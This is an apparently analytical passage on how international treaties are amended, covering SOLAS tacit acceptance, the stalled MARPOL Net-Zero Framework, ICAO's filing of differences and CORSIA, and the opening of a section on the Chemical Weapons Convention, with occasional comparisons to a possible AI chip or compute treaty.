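Tacit acceptance sped up SOLAS amendments so much that they could enter into force faster than shipyards, equipment makers and inspectors could conveniently deal with them. Between January 2011 and July 2017, new amendments entered into force on eleven different dates. A yard designing a ship during those years had to work out which version of each rule would apply to the ship.

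SOLAS amendments now follow a four-year cycle. Amendments that the committee adopted at its two 2016 sessions, in June 2017 and in May 2018 all entered into force on 1 January 2020. The next common date was 1 January 2024, when amendments to SOLAS and related codes from five successive sessions took effect, according to an IMO list. They included an overhaul of ships' distress-call radio system and new requirements for mooring equipment. Lloyd's Register's *Future IMO and ILO Legislation* (2024), a guide from a company that inspects and certifies ships, gives 1 January 2028 as the next date.

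The wait depends on when in the four-year cycle the committee acts. The amendments of May 2016 and May 2018 took effect on the same date, about 43 months after the first set and 19 months after the second. If a dangerous defect were discovered just after the cut-off for one starting date, the ordinary cycle would leave the old rule in place for several more years.

A circular issued by the committee allows it to depart from the cycle in exceptional circumstances. Lloyd's Register gives the example of the coronavirus pandemic, whose disruption led IMO to add 1 January 2026 as an extra date. In May 2024 the committee chose that date for a rule that requires ships to report containers lost overboard, and the regular 2028 date for a rule on emergency towing arrangements on large new ships other than tankers. A new SOLAS chapter on ships that carry industrial personnel, such as wind-farm workers,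 also took effect between the regular dates, on 1 July 2024.

The cycle is the committee's own practice. Article VIII would allow an urgent amendment to enter into force as early as 18 months after adoption, but no exception to the cycle can shorten that minimum, however serious the danger. If an AI treaty copied Article VIII without adding an emergency procedure, a training limit revised in response to a newly discovered training method would also take at least 18 months after adoption to enter into force.

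### New duties for new ships

Refitting a ship can cost far more than including the same feature in its design. Under Article VIII, an amendment that changes the structure of ships applies only to ships whose keels are laid, or which reach a similar stage of construction, on or after the day it enters into force, unless it expressly provides otherwise. By default, then, a new rule on hull strength doesn't oblige owners to rebuild ships that are already at sea.

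For equipment and operations, each amendment sets its own scope. The rules that took effect on 1 January 2026 illustrate the range, which IMO (2026) describes:

- Container ships and bulk carriers of at least 3,000 gross tonnage must have an electronic inclinometer, a device that records how far the ship rolls, but only if they were built on or after that date.
- New ships may not use or store fire-fighting foam containing PFOS, a harmful chemical. Older ships have until their first survey on or after the same date to comply.
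- New requirements for ventilation in fully enclosed lifeboats apply only to lifeboats installed from 1 January 2029.
- The duty to report lost containers applies to every ship at once, since it needs no new equipment.

Most new rules also apply to existing ships. Lloyd's Register lists 26 items for 1 January 2026, some of them from other shipping treaties, and marks three as applying only to new ships. A fourth, on fire safety on vehicle decks, applies to passenger ferries of any age but only to new cargo ships with such decks. The other 22 are marked as applying to ships of any age. They include the lifeboat rule, but also rules on crew training and handling dangerous goods that don't require an owner to rebuild anything. The limit to new ships matters most where compliance would be expensive.

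A rule that applies only to ships whose construction starts after a set date takes a long time to reach most of the fleet, because merchant ships stay in service for decades. It also gives owners a reason to start building just before the deadline. Lloyd's Register warns that some requirements depend on the delivery date as well as the date the keel is laid, so a ship finished late may need different equipment or a different design from the one in the contract. If an AI treaty exempted training runs already under way when a limit changed, developers, like shipowners, would have a reason to start early.

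### What happens to ships of states that objected

IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. Each government enforces them on the ships that fly its flag, sets the penalties, and issues certificates to ships that have passed inspection. Inspectors in foreign ports normally accept those certificates as proof that a ship meets the standard. If they have clear grounds to believe that the ship or its equipment doesn't substantially match its certificate, they must keep it in port until it can sail without danger to the passengers or crew. A ship can therefore be detained abroad even if its own government is lax.

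A state that objects to an amendment weakens the protection its ships get from their certificates. Suppose a state objects to an amendment on fire detection, which then enters into force for the others. Under Article VIII, a state that has accepted the amendment no longer has to honour the objector's certificates on fire detection, but it must still honour them on everything else, such as lifeboats and radio equipment. Its port inspectors could then examine the fire detectors on the objector's ships instead of relying on the certificates.

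Article VIII only removes the port state's duty to accept the certificate. It does not say that the port state may apply the new rule to the ship. But states have wide powers over foreign ships in their own ports, so a government could probably make the new equipment a condition of entry. The objecting state would still have no obligation under the amendment, but its shipowners would have to comply if they wanted to trade in that government's ports.

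If a state only postpones an amendment, however, other states must keep honouring its certificates while the exemption lasts. A government that wants more time therefore has good reason to use the temporary exemption, as Egypt and Panama appear to have done, rather than object.

When France approved the convention, it declared that this provision was contrary to international law and that it would therefore not recognise any use of it against French ships. France did not explain its reasoning in the declaration, but an obvious argument is that a state should not have to comply with a rule it has not accepted, and penalising its ships comes close to imposing the rule anyway. The reply is that other governments only promised to trust foreign certificates on agreed terms, which included Article VIII from the beginning. On that view, a state that objects loses a benefit on one subject but takes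 on no new duty. The disagreement would matter in practice only if France objected to an amendment and another government then refused French certificates.

The pressure to comply also depends on where a ship trades. A ship that sails only between ports in objecting states would never meet an inspector entitled to disregard its certificate. A ship that regularly calls at ports in accepting states might have to meet the new standard to avoid delays, and its owner could decide to install the equipment while its government still objects.

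## The shipping climate deal of 2025 and 2026: when states refused tacit acceptance

In 2025 governments at the IMO tried to use tacit acceptance for a rule that would make shipowners pay for greenhouse gas emissions. Opponents objected both to the rule and to treating silence as consent to something so large.

The rule is the Net-Zero Framework, which IMO (2025) describes as a new Chapter 5 of Annex VI to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. Annex VI already covers ships' air pollution and energy efficiency.

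### A fuel standard with a charge attached

The framework would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which according to IMO produce over 85 per cent of shipping's emissions. One of its two linked parts is a fuel standard, which would limit the greenhouse gases a ship may emit per unit of energy it uses, counting emissions from both producing and burning the fuel. The average is now 93.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, and the limit would tighten every year.

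The second part is a price on emissions over the limit. A ship has to cover its excess with credits it saved earlier or got from cleaner ships, or by paying into a fund run by IMO. If the limit were 85 grams per megajoule and a ship used 500 million megajoules of average fuel in a year, its excess would be 8.3 grams per megajoule, or 4,150 tonnes in all. The fund would reward ships that run on near-zero-emission fuels and help poorer countries with research, training and the costs of the change.

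The Trump administration calls IMO's Net-Zero Framework a "carbon tax". IMO rejects that label because a ship pays only for emissions above set thresholds and no national treasury gets the money. Williams and Sutton (2025), in *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization’s Net-Zero Framework*, call the framework potentially the first binding global carbon pricing mechanism under international law.

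### How MARPOL's Article 16 works

MARPOL's amendment rule is close to the one in SOLAS. It has the same six-month circulation period and the same two-thirds vote, which takes place in IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee. The text is in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986), a South African statute with the convention attached. Only the 108 parties to Annex VI can vote on the framework, and abstentions don't count.

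The objection period can be as short as ten months, compared with a year under SOLAS, so an amendment can enter into force as soon as 16 months after adoption. The blocking thresholds are the same as in SOLAS, except that exactly a third of the parties can stop an amendment, where SOLAS requires more than a third. The rule requiring ships to report their fuel consumption went through this procedure. The IMO resolution adopting it, *MEPC.278(70)*, set 1 September 2017 as the date it would count as accepted.

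Article 16 also lets the committee decide, when it adopts a change to an annex, that the change needs explicit instead of tacit acceptance. The SOLAS procedure has no such clause.

| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Governments that oppose the change | Governments that agree with it |
| Threshold with 108 parties | 36 objections stop it | 72 acceptances bring it into force |
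| Tonnage | Objectors with half of world tonnage also stop it | The accepting states must also have half of world tonnage |
| Entry into force | 16 months after adoption at the earliest, on a date known in advance | Six months after the last acceptance needed, whenever that comes |
| Who has to comply | Every party that has not opted out | Only the parties that accepted |

Article 16 doesn't specify what majority the committee needs to choose explicit acceptance. IMO committees ordinarily decide by simple majority, and amendments need two thirds to be adopted. If the two-thirds rule covers only adoption, a simple majority could require explicit acceptance for an amendment that needs two thirds to pass.

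### From approval to adjournment

The committee approved the draft in April 2025, which cleared it for circulation. The vote was 63 to 16 with 24 abstentions, according to IMarEST's *Experts' latest responses as IMO's climate deal sets course for net zero*, an article from a marine engineers' institute. That was 80 per cent of the votes cast, above the two thirds that adoption would require. But the United States did not attend the meeting, and several states with strong views abstained. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account from a shipowners' association, called the support "less than impressive". Over the summer, the United States campaigned against the framework and threatened measures against countries that backed it.

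The committee met in extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the text. On the second day the United States proposed explicit acceptance, in a document that IMO gave to gCaptain, a shipping news site. Saudi Arabia supported the idea. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reported that most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, led by Denmark, Canada, Australia and EU states. The committee was close to voting on the question when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year.

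That motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. According to CIMAC (2025), an engine-industry association, China and India changed position and voted to adjourn, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had all supported the framework in April, abstained.

Adjourning took only a simple majority. If the same delegations had voted the same way on adoption, the framework would have received 46 per cent of the votes. The result could have been different, because 127 delegations took part in the adjournment vote but only 108 states could vote on adoption, and some governments that wanted a delay might have voted yes. Still, the opponents needed only a little over a third of the votes to defeat adoption, and the adjournment postponed the vote that would have shown whether they had enough.

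### Why the opponents did not wait for the objection period

If the committee had adopted the framework under tacit acceptance, its opponents would have had at least ten months to gather objections from 36 states, or from states with half of the world's tonnage. Each objecting government would have had to file a formal refusal, a much bigger step than voting for a delay.

A single government could also have opted out. MARPOL makes this easier than SOLAS does. Until the day an annex amendment enters into force, a party can notify IMO that the amendment will bind it only with its express approval. Article 16 lists this notice separately from an objection, so it probably doesn't count towards the blocking threshold. The United States gave this notice for the 2001 amendments on oil tankers, which would otherwise have bound it from 1 September 2002. According to MarineLink, the United States preferred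 its own Oil Pollution Act, which had different rules on tanker design and on retiring single-hull ships.

The same notice would have achieved much less against the Net-Zero Framework. Under Article 16 of MARPOL, a party that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment. Article 5, in the text kept by the IEA Database Project, an archive of environmental treaties, requires parties to give the ships of non-parties no more favourable treatment than their own. Together, these provisions mean that ports in accepting states would apply the fuel standard to American ships anyway. MARPOL thus seems to oblige an accepting state to apply the new rule to an objector's ships, whereas SOLAS only frees it from having to trust the objector's certificates.

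Most American cargo on foreign-flagged ships would be affected too, whatever notice the United States filed. A government that wanted to protect its trade from the charge therefore had to stop the amendment for every country, and the easiest place to do that was the committee. Since the committee adopted nothing, no government had to decide whether to object. The dispute, though bitter, therefore gives no evidence of how MARPOL's blocking thresholds would work under pressure, or whether 36 governments would file objections.

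### A known date against express consent

The main argument for tacit acceptance is that it helps shipowners plan. They order vessels and fuel years ahead, and BIMCO stresses that the procedure gives them a definite date. It notes that tacit acceptance has been the norm for MARPOL and SOLAS amendments for about fifty years. The framework's timetable also depended on the procedure. Some deadlines were due to begin as soon as the 16 months were over, and the first monitoring year was due to start on 1 January 2028. BIMCO would not rule out some requirements applying retroactively if the rule entered into force later than that.

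Explicit acceptance might also have meant no framework at all, because it would have needed 72 states to accept. In the April vote, 63 states supported the framework, and researchers at University College London (UCL) later counted 59 that backed it at the committee's session in spring 2026. Even if every supporter had ratified, the total would have fallen short. The six SOLAS amendments that stalled at IMO in the 1960s and 1970s suggest that many states would have taken years to ratify.

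The United States called explicit acceptance a "simple way to forestall" concerns about cost and division, and said it would not alter IMO's work timetable. That is true of the committee's meetings, but the date by which ships would have to comply would change. The United States also accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". In March 2026 it wrote in a paper that tacit acceptance is "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue" (quoted in Shipping Telegraph, 2026).

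The same paper asked IMO to end consideration of the framework and ruled out any levy, penalty or multilateral fund, so the United States would have opposed the measure under either procedure. The procedural argument may be tactical and still have some force. Legislatures usually guard the power to impose charges, and here a government could commit its shipowners to paying an international fund by not objecting. Supporters can answer that two thirds of the voting states must first agree, and that a legislature would have ten months or more to make its government object. The port rule weakens that answer, because a state that opts out still has its ships charged abroad.

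The argument is much stronger for creating the charge than for changing its level later. The parties to the Montreal Protocol separated those two steps when they added HFCs by amendment and allowed the HFC limits to be adjusted afterwards. Nobody appears to have based a compromise at IMO on a similar split. BIMCO wanted governments to revise the text so that tacit acceptance could still apply, and expected them to reconsider the economic part first.

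### Does a charge belong in Annex VI?

Some delegations went further and argued in November 2026 that any mechanism with mandatory contributions falls outside Annex VI, according to *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) from Ship & Bunker, a marine-fuel news service. If they are right, the committee cannot choose which procedure to use. Article 16 requires a change to an annex to "relate to the substance" of that annex. A new annex must follow the procedure for amending the convention's articles, which requires explicit acceptance.

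The best case for keeping the payments in Annex VI is probably that they are one way of complying with a limit on fuel, which is a normal subject for the annex, and a ship that meets the limit pays nothing. The fund is harder to defend as part of an air-pollution annex, because some of its money would go to training and development that have little to do with ships' exhaust. According to BIMCO, IMO's legal division advised that MARPOL could contain the measure if the parties so decided. In practice, this leaves the question to the governments that disagree about the measure itself, although Article 10 of the convention allows a party to demand arbitration over its interpretation if negotiation fails.

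The Kyoto Protocol avoided this kind of argument by naming the annex that tacit acceptance could not change. MARPOL has only the general test of substance. A treaty on AI chips with a similar test could lead to the same dispute the first time someone proposed a fee on large training runs.

### The emission control area that passed

The October 2025 agenda also included an emission control area for the North-East Atlantic, where ships would have to meet stricter limits on sulphur, nitrogen oxides and soot. The adjournment delayed that measure too, according to *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025), which the ship-certification company DNV wrote for its customers. BIMCO called the control area one of three "hostage" amendments, all of which it considered fairly uncontroversial.

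The committee adopted the control area at its next regular session, from 27 April to 1 May 2026. The area reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coasts of eight countries and territories, from Greenland to Portugal. Ships inside it may burn fuel with at most 0.10 per cent sulphur unless they clean their exhaust to the same standard. The control area enters into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months after the session closed, and its requirements apply a year later, according to the National Law Review (2026). Governments therefore have until about the beginning of March 2027 to object.

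The control area will also raise fuel bills, so cost alone can't explain why it passed and the framework stalled. The framework is worldwide and far more expensive, but the measures also differ in other ways. The control area adds a region to a type of rule already in Annex VI, and it won't require shipowners to pay IMO.

At the same spring session, the committee left the framework unchanged and set up a working group to look for a compromise. In UCL's full count, published by Ship & Bunker (2026), 59 states wanted to build on the framework and 51 wanted to reopen it. A rival proposal from Japan had seven supporters, and one led by Argentina had 24. Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registers, was among the 51, so the tonnage threshold could matter if the framework ever reached the objection stage.

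### The session of November and December 2026

The framework came through another round of talks in September largely intact (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). The working group met from 23 to 27 November but did not agree on a text. Some governments even objected to formally recognizing a summary of the informal talks (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026). Most of the states that spoke still supported the original design.

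The committee opened its regular session on Monday 30 November. It had planned to finish on Thursday and resume the adjourned extraordinary session on Friday 4 December. IMO had circulated the framework for adoption only at that extraordinary session. Il Nautilus' *Regole globali sul carbonio nel trasporto marittimo* (2026) reported that on the first day delegates agreed without dissent to a proposal from the chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, to negotiate all week instead. The regular session therefore took over the Friday, and adoption in 2026 was no longer realistic. Delegates still expected to adopt changes to the ballast-water convention and the engine-emissions code that week, according to PortNews' *IMO chief tells delegates to deliver global greenhouse gas measure* (2026).

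As of 3 December, governments were heading for further talks in 2027 on a revised proposal that would reopen the fuel targets and change the two price tiers. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) gave 2029 as the likely year of entry into force, subject to the closing plenary's approval the next day. The plenary also had to decide whether to reconvene the extraordinary session in 2027 or take a different route, according to *Decarbonizzazione dello shipping, Vanuatu accusa la «mafia del petrolio»* (Blueconomy, 2026).

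Substantial changes to the text would restart the six-month circulation period. A new draft sent out in mid-December 2026 could come up for adoption in June 2027 and enter into force in October 2028, close to the 1 January 2029 start date that UCL considered possible. That timetable assumes tacit acceptance, and the committee would still have to decide whether to use it when adopting the text.

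## ICAO: aviation standards from which a state may declare a difference

Opponents of the shipping charge had to stop it before adoption, since foreign ports would have applied it to their ships anyway. A government that dislikes an aviation standard has less reason to fight it, because it can let the standard pass, keep its own rule, and tell ICAO how the two differ.

ICAO works under the Chicago Convention, which was signed on 7 December 1944 and came into force on 4 April 1947. The full text is in the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948). ICAO now has 193 member states and, by its own count, more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, most of them in the convention's 19 annexes.

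### Twenty-four votes to adopt, ninety-seven to stop

Article 37 commits states to seek "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules and requires ICAO to adopt standards for that purpose. It lists eleven subjects, including air traffic control, pilots' licences and airworthiness, and also covers any other appropriate matter concerning the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. Article 54(l) makes ICAO's Council responsible for adopting the standards. The Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, elects the Council every three years and must give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport. The Council had 21 seats in 1944 and has 36 today.

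Under Article 90, a new annex or an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of all Council members, currently 24 states, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Council then submits the text to every member state. It becomes effective within three months, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of member states (97 of 193) register their disapproval first. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, no majority had done so in more than 70 years.

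An eighth of the membership can therefore adopt a standard, but blocking one takes half. Under SOLAS, objections from just over a third of the parties can block an amendment. Governments can accept ICAO's rule because they don't have to change their law to match a standard if they give notice that their law differs. Panama went further when it signed the convention, declaring that it regarded the annexes as "recommendations only". ICAO's position is that standards have "a conditional binding force", meaning that a standard binds a state to the extent that the state has not notified a difference.

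The convention itself is much harder to change. Under Article 94, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by at least two thirds of the member states (129), and it binds only the states that ratify it. The Assembly can also decide that a state loses its membership if it fails to ratify an important amendment in time.

A proposed amendment to an ICAO standard typically takes about two years to reach adoption. The Council normally adopts amendments in March. They become effective about four months later, when the period for disapproval ends, and applicable in November. By the November date, each state must either apply the new standard or have declared a difference.

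The Council can set a different applicability date. It chose 26 November 2026 for standards on certifying remotely piloted aircraft, according to Freight News. Changing a published date requires another amendment. The United States and Thailand raised this drawback at the 2022 Assembly in the United States' paper *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*.

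### Filing a difference

Under Article 38, a state must notify ICAO of the difference immediately if it finds it impracticable to comply with a standard in every respect, doesn't bring its rules into line after an amendment, or considers a different rule necessary. After an amendment, the state has sixty days from adoption to give notice or indicate what it proposes to do. The Council must then immediately tell all the other states.

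In practice, ICAO gives states more than sixty days to declare a difference. The Council adopted its standards on carbon offsetting on 27 June 2018, so the sixty days would have ended on 26 August. In the letter announcing the standards, ICAO's *Adoption of the First Edition of Annex 16, Volume IV* (2018), the Secretary General asked states to report differences before 1 December, a month before the standards became applicable.

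She set a separate deadline of 22 October for disapprovals and warned that a disapproval doesn't count as a difference. ICAO (2020) repeated the warning when it amended the annex on border formalities. A state that only registers its disapproval is bound if the standard takes effect. A SOLAS objection both exempts the state and helps to block the amendment, but ICAO has a separate notice for each, so a state can exempt itself without helping to block the standard.

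A state does not need approval to declare a difference. It judges for itself what is impracticable or necessary, and it can also give notice later if its practice departs from a standard it used to follow. By contrast, a SOLAS party that lets the objection period pass can get at most a temporary exemption.

ICAO sorts differences into three categories. Suppose a standard requires airline captains to have 1,500 hours of flying experience.

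| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The national rule is more demanding than the standard | The state requires 1,800 hours |
| B | The national rule is different in character, or reaches the same aim by other means | The state replaces some of the hours with tests in a simulator |
| C | The national rule is less protective, or the state applies the standard only partly or not at all | The state requires 1,200 hours, or has no rule |

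When deciding whether to declare a difference, a state has to look at its practice as well as its laws. Under ICAO's guidance, governments should consider whether they have the staff, equipment and enforcement that a standard needs. A government that copies the 1,500-hour rule into its law but never checks pilots' logbooks should therefore file a category C difference, though few governments are likely to want to admit in writing that they don't enforce a rule.

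A notice of difference must describe the difference, give the reason for it, and state any date by which the government plans to comply. A state doesn't have to file one if a standard doesn't apply to its aviation. For example, a country that doesn't design or build aircraft, and has no rules on the subject, can ignore the standards on aircraft design.

Article 38 applies only to standards, which ICAO considers it necessary to apply uniformly. ICAO considers uniform application of recommended practices desirable but not necessary. The Assembly has urged governments to report departures from recommended practices too, but they are not required to.

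Filing a difference works because states apply ICAO standards to aircraft through national regulations, which can differ from the standard. Chips that enforced an AI standard directly would need a separate ruleset for each state that differed.

### Over the high seas

Under Article 12, a state may not differ from ICAO's rules of flight and manoeuvre over the high seas, where "the rules in force shall be those established under this Convention". Each state makes these rules for its own territory, but has to keep them as close to ICAO's as possible.

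ICAO's rules require two aircraft approaching each other head-on to turn right. If one state told pilots in its airspace to turn left, that would also work as long as visiting pilots knew about it, because everyone there would turn left. Over the Atlantic, no state's territorial rule applies. If each aircraft followed the law of its country of registration, one pilot might turn right and the other left.

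For this one subject, the Council can make rules by 24 votes that bind every member state over the oceans, and no state can opt out. A government that opposes such a rule is in much the same position as one that opposes a Montreal adjustment, although it can still try to persuade 96 other governments to join it in disapproving the rule. Leaving the convention takes a year's notice under Article 95.

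The rule in Article 12 covers how aircraft fly, not airworthiness or pilots' licences. The convention does not apply to military, customs and police aircraft, though states undertake to regulate those aircraft with due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. Under Article 89, states keep their freedom of action if they are at war, or if they declare a national emergency and notify the Council.

### What a difference costs

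Other states may stop recognising the certificates and licences of a state that files a difference. Article 33 obliges states to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness and crew licences only if the issuing state's requirements are "equal to or above" ICAO's minimum standards. A state that requires 1,200 hours of experience, which is below the minimum, therefore loses its right to recognition, while one that requires 1,800 keeps it.

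Articles 39 and 40 also require a pilot who doesn't fully meet the international standard to have the shortcomings listed on the licence. The pilot may fly abroad only with the permission of each state entered, including states the pilot only flies over. An aircraft that failed an airworthiness standard when it was certified must have its shortcomings recorded in a similar way and needs the same permissions. Another country may also refuse to register it.

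These costs don't arise immediately. Articles 41 and 42 exempt aircraft types whose makers submitted a prototype for certification before a new airworthiness standard was three years old. They also exempt pilots who got their licences before a new qualification standard was one year old, but only until the standard is five years old. SOLAS also exempts most existing ships from new structural rules.

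The consequences of departing from a standard also depend on its subject. If a government departs from a standard on pilots' licences, other states may turn away its airlines. It loses nothing under Article 33 by departing from a standard on customs forms or carbon offsets, because no certificate depends on those standards.

Some governments go further and restrict airlines from countries with weak supervision. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign aviation authority meets ICAO's standards for overseeing its airlines. If the authority fails, its airlines can't add flights to the United States, and US airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under US flight codes. These limits applied to Mexico from May 2021 to September 2023. The European Union publishes a list of airlines that may not fly there, and sometimes bans every airline that a particular authority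 supervises.

These measures depend on how well a state inspects its airlines, regardless of what it has told ICAO, so they can penalise a state that never filed a difference. By contrast, Articles 39 and 40 work only if the state endorses its own substandard licences and certificates, which gives a government with weak controls a reason not to endorse them.

The convention's own penalties apply mostly to states and airlines that lose a formal dispute. Any state can ask the Council to settle a disagreement over the convention or its annexes if negotiation fails, and the losing side can appeal to arbitration or an international court. Other states must close their airspace to an airline that the Council finds is defying the final decision, and the Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state in default.

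### How many states file, and how many should

By June 2024, 188 states, or 97 per cent of ICAO's members, had notified differences through its online system, according to ICAO's slides for a training workshop, *USOAP CMA Online Framework (OLF) and Electronic Filing of Differences (EFOD) System* (2024). But the figure counts every state that has ever used the system, including any whose records are years out of date or cover only some annexes.

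Responses to individual amendments were far less complete. ICAO (2018) reported fewer than 50 responses, or about a quarter of member states, to its letters about amendments to Annex 9, which covers border formalities. That count includes states that wrote to confirm that they complied. ICAO therefore did not know whether many states had implemented most of the annex. Letters about a specific standard got more replies. Border formalities involve immigration, customs and health departments as well as the aviation authority, so response rates may be higher for annexes that one agency handles alone.

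ICAO's governing bodies have complained repeatedly that notifications are late or out of date. Venezuela's *Development of Guidance Material for the Identification and Notification of Differences* (2013), a paper for the Assembly, says that ICAO's published lists of differences might be inaccurate as a result, which could affect safety. It attributes the problem to a lack of training and clear instructions. Wealthy countries still had trouble with the work in 2025. ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025) describes a workshop where officials from 15 European states discussed the practical difficulties.

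Nobody knows how many states depart from standards without notifying ICAO, because the missing notices are what would reveal the departures. ICAO's safety audits provide a partial check. Auditors ask a standard list of questions about how a state supervises aviation and mark each answer satisfactory or not. ICAO turns the results into a percentage called effective implementation, and the state must submit a plan to correct each failing. States also assess themselves, but the official score comes from ICAO's own audits and checks.

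The online system displays a state's audit results alongside its reported level of compliance. A state that reported almost full compliance but did badly in the audit would face questions about the discrepancy. However, the audit covers a state's ability to supervise aviation, while the notices cover individual standards, so a low audit score shows that something is wrong without identifying which differences the state should have filed. The notices are on a restricted website, which also limits outsiders' ability to make the comparison.

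### CORSIA: a contested standard

In 2016 the Assembly decided to create the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). It requires airlines to cancel carbon credits to compensate for emissions above a baseline. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project elsewhere has avoided or removed. ICAO put the scheme's rules into Annex 16, on environmental protection, instead of negotiating a new treaty. The steps below come from the 2018 letter and from ICAO's *Proposal for the First Edition of Annex 16, Volume IV* (2017).

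| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2017 | ICAO circulates the draft, for comment by 5 March 2018 |
| 27 June 2018 | The Council adopts the standards |
| 22 October 2018 | The standards become effective, and the time for disapproval ends |
| 1 December 2018 | Differences are due |
| 1 January 2019 | Airlines have to start monitoring and reporting emissions |
| 1 January 2021 | Offsetting requirements apply |

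The Council later used the same procedure to lower the scheme's baseline. In 2022 the Assembly agreed that from 2024 the baseline would be 85 per cent of 2019 emissions instead of 100 per cent (ICAO 2025). An airline's obligation for a year is its emissions on covered routes multiplied by a growth factor, which is the share of the whole sector's emissions above the baseline. Suppose the sector emitted 600 million tonnes on covered routes in both 2019 and 2025. With the original baseline, no airline would have an obligation for 2025. With the new baseline of 510 million tonnes, the sector would be 90 million tonnes over, and the growth factor would be 90 / 600 = 15 per cent. An airline that emitted 2 million tonnes would have to cancel 300,000 credits.

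The Council adopted this change in March 2023, and it became applicable on 1 January 2024, when the second edition of ICAO's *Annex 16, Volume IV* (2023) replaced the first. A Montreal adjustment also takes about nine months to enter into force, but here any state could have kept the old baseline by filing a notice.

Opponents of CORSIA mostly objected in the Assembly. In 2019 Brazil, China, India and Russia were among the states that entered reservations to parts of the resolution on CORSIA, and China's reservations, as ICAO recorded them, included one to the title. Russia complained that the Assembly had rejected its proposals, drafted with China and supported by India, without due discussion. In 2022 China, Eritrea, Russia and Venezuela voiced reservations to the climate and CORSIA resolutions, according to ICAO. No state entered a reservation at the 2025 Assembly, although China had proposed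 revising CORSIA's baseline, according to the ICAO committee's report.

These reservations recorded a government's disagreement with an Assembly resolution. If even a formal disapproval of a standard doesn't count as a difference, a reservation to a resolution presumably doesn't either. The monitoring and reporting standards would then still have applied to states that reserved their position but filed no difference.

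Most opponents didn't need to declare a difference to avoid the offsetting itself. Until the end of 2026, states choose whether to take part, and a route is covered only if the countries at both ends do. India stayed out of the voluntary phases, so flights between India and a participating country created no offsetting obligation for the airlines of either. The route rule keeps competition fair between airlines flying the same route, but it puts much less pressure on a government to join than MARPOL's port rule does.

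From 2027 the scheme becomes mandatory for states that meet ICAO's criteria. ICAO's list for that year has 134 participants, including India (Financial Express, *India's airlines face new carbon-credit rules in 2027*, 2026). China will take part from 2027 to 2029 (CAPA, *China to participate in CORSIA for 2027 to 2029*, 2026). The airline association IATA estimated that airlines would need at least 169.5 million credits for 2024 to 2026, but only about 43 million were available. If the shortage lasts, airlines will put pressure on their governments, and declaring a difference under Article 38 would be an obvious way to relieve it.

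The European Union's differences show how much a government can change while staying inside the system. In March 2025, nearly fifteen months after the second edition became applicable, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) set out the notices that member states should file on it. Some of the differences are small. European airlines must report their emissions by 31 March, a month earlier than ICAO requires (category A). Europe also exempts some flights, such as those for scientific research, from monitoring (category C).

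The largest difference concerns flights within the European Economic Area and between it and Switzerland or the United Kingdom. European states do not apply CORSIA's offsetting to these flights because regional emissions trading systems already cover them. The Commission wanted governments to file this as category A, arguing that the European system is stricter. Flights within the area emitted 49.1 million tonnes in 2022. Airlines received free allowances for 23.1 million tonnes and had to pay for the other 26 million. The Commission estimated that CORSIA would have required offsets for about 5 million tonnes in 2024.

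On those figures, the Commission has a good case that its system covers more emissions. But the 2025 Assembly reaffirmed CORSIA as the only global market-based measure for international aviation, meant to avoid "a possible patchwork" of national and regional schemes. A government that shares that aim could reasonably call the European practice a failure to apply the standard, which is category C. The filing state picks the category, and a government that disputes it would have to negotiate or take the matter to the Council.

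## Two variants: one state's objection in the chemical weapons treaty, one state's rejection in the health regulations

A government that dislikes an aviation standard can keep its own rule without changing the standard for other countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a change to the technical annexes binds every party, but one party's objection is enough to take the change out of the faster approval procedure. The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries detect and report disease outbreaks, give each state even more freedom than ICAO does. A state can reject a whole amendment on any subject without giving a reason, and the amendment still takes effect for the other states, however many reject it.

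### What the chemical lists do

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Parties declare relevant factories and laboratories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit them. The convention is closer to an agreement on AI chips than treaties on ships, aircraft or refrigerants are, because it deals with weapons and lets rival states check one another.

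The chemical weapons treaty's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them, and the strictest duties apply to these chemicals. Schedules 2 and 3 hold chemicals that also have substantial peaceful uses.

Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that the treaty's ban extends beyond the chemicals listed in its schedules. Under its "general-purpose criterion", any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. An unlisted poison is therefore still illegal as a weapon, but its makers escape the routine declarations and inspections. An AI treaty that relied only on a compute limit would have no such general ban to fall back on once the limit was out of date.

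### The procedure in Article XV

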